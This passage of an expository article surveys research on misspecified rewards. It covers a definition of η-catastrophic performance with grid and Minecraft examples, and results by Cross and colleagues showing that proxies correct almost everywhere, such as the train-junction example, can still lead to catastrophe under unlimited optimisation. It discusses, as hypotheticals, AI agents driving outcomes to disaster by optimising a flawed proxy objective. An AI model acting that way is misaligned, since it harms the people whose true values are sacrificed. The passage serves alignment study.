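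The new definition starts from the baseline value, the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. A robot that breaks a vase may do slightly worse than this, which is harmful but no catastrophe. A second reference, the orthogonal value, therefore sets the scale. It is the expected return of a sequence of states that is unrelated to the true reward and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. Performance is η-catastrophic if it is at most

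η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value,

where η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the agent has wiped out everything that made the baseline better than an unrelated course of events.

The worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps around at the edges. The reward is close to 1 near one randomly placed square and close to −1 near another. People have moved the state towards the good square before the agent becomes available. Without the agent, they continue to move it one step closer with probability 0.8 per step until it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the starting square would be worth about 4.1 on average, and further progress adds about 3.7, for a baseline value of about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0 because a square chosen without regard to the reward is as likely to be near the bad square as near the good one.

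An agent that froze the state at its starting square would get 4.1 instead of 7.8. It would destroy nothing, but it would still be 0.47-catastrophic because the scale counts lost progress as well as damage. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that no path through this grid would seem like a real catastrophe to anyone.

The grid also shows how much the information bound depends on the rewards being independent. The positions of the two special squares determine the whole reward function, so there are only about 5.3 million possible reward functions, and a designer could specify the true one exactly in 23 bits.

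They give a more intuitive example of a catastrophe in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Suppose the designer has spent a long time building a city and fears one in which every building looks like a giant spider. Specifying the uniform distribution over all arrangements of a billion blocks takes only 12 symbols of Python, apart from some standard code. A sample from this distribution will almost never be a city that the designer wants, or one full of spider buildings. They argue informally that no other program this short could describe either city. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case. The ideal city could have the shortest description in a programming language invented for that purpose, but they expect all common languages to give the same result as Python.

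Before adopting orthogonal value, Marklund and colleagues used the expected return of a maximally competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences, including in an early version of their paper on catastrophe. They dropped this measure because whether such an agent does badly depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious, and they didn't want their definition to depend on those facts. Under the new definition, someone who claims that optimising an unrelated goal would be catastrophic has to show it. The change makes little difference to Theorem 1, where all outcomes have the same expected reward, so an outcome chosen by optimising an unrelated reward function is worth the same on average as one chosen at random.

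### Nearly perfect proxies

A proxy can carry complete information about the true reward and still be unsafe. For example, optimising the true reward with its sign reversed leads to the worst possible result. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study less obvious cases, in which a proxy agrees with the true reward almost everywhere.

They call a proxy catastrophic if the average true value falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation increases without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation. They also define partial catastrophes, in which the true value ends at or below some chosen level. In November, Marklund and colleagues noted that this level isn't tied to any reference value, whereas full catastrophe means the worst case.

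In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy with the same first three values but a value of 1 for the crash is correct for three of the four settings, yet optimising it causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, there is a proxy with only one wrong value that leads to catastrophe when optimised. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so a proxy could have the wrong value for only one setting in a million and still be catastrophic.

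People who regard many states as perfect are safer by this standard. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy usually has to be wrong about at least 100 states, because it must undervalue all the perfect ones and overvalue a terrible one. But when states vary continuously, no limit on the share of errors is strict enough to rule out a catastrophe, because a proxy can follow the true value almost everywhere and still have a very narrow spike at the worst point.

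Cross and colleagues also extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy always leads to a point where no attribute can increase without another decreasing, so the possible damage depends on the worst of these points. Suppose the true value is 2a + b, and the agent can choose any non-negative a and b with a² + b² ≤ 1. The best possible value is 2.24. A proxy of a + 2b leads to a value of 1.79, and a proxy that puts almost all its weight on b leads to a value close to 1, which is the lower limit for proxies of this kind.

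These results show that bad proxies exist, but not how likely they are. To estimate that, Cross and colleagues would need a probability distribution over proxies rather than over true rewards. In the railway example, suppose the proxy gives a value of 1 to one randomly chosen setting and is right about the rest. The chance of a crash is then one in four, and the average true value is 0.5. With a million states, a random error is very unlikely to fall on the worst one, but the agent will still go to whichever state it falls on. If most states are worthless, as most arrangements of Minecraft blocks are, the agent will probably end up in a worthless one.

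Errors produced by training are unlikely to be uniformly random. One alternative is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to proxies with shorter programs. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal summary of their work, Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of programming language can make the resulting probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small. They suggest choosing a language that matches the preferences of a real learning algorithm. They add that a small enough limit on the error in every state would rule out the worst proxies, but they doubt that anyone could guarantee this, because a change in one tiny region can break the limit.
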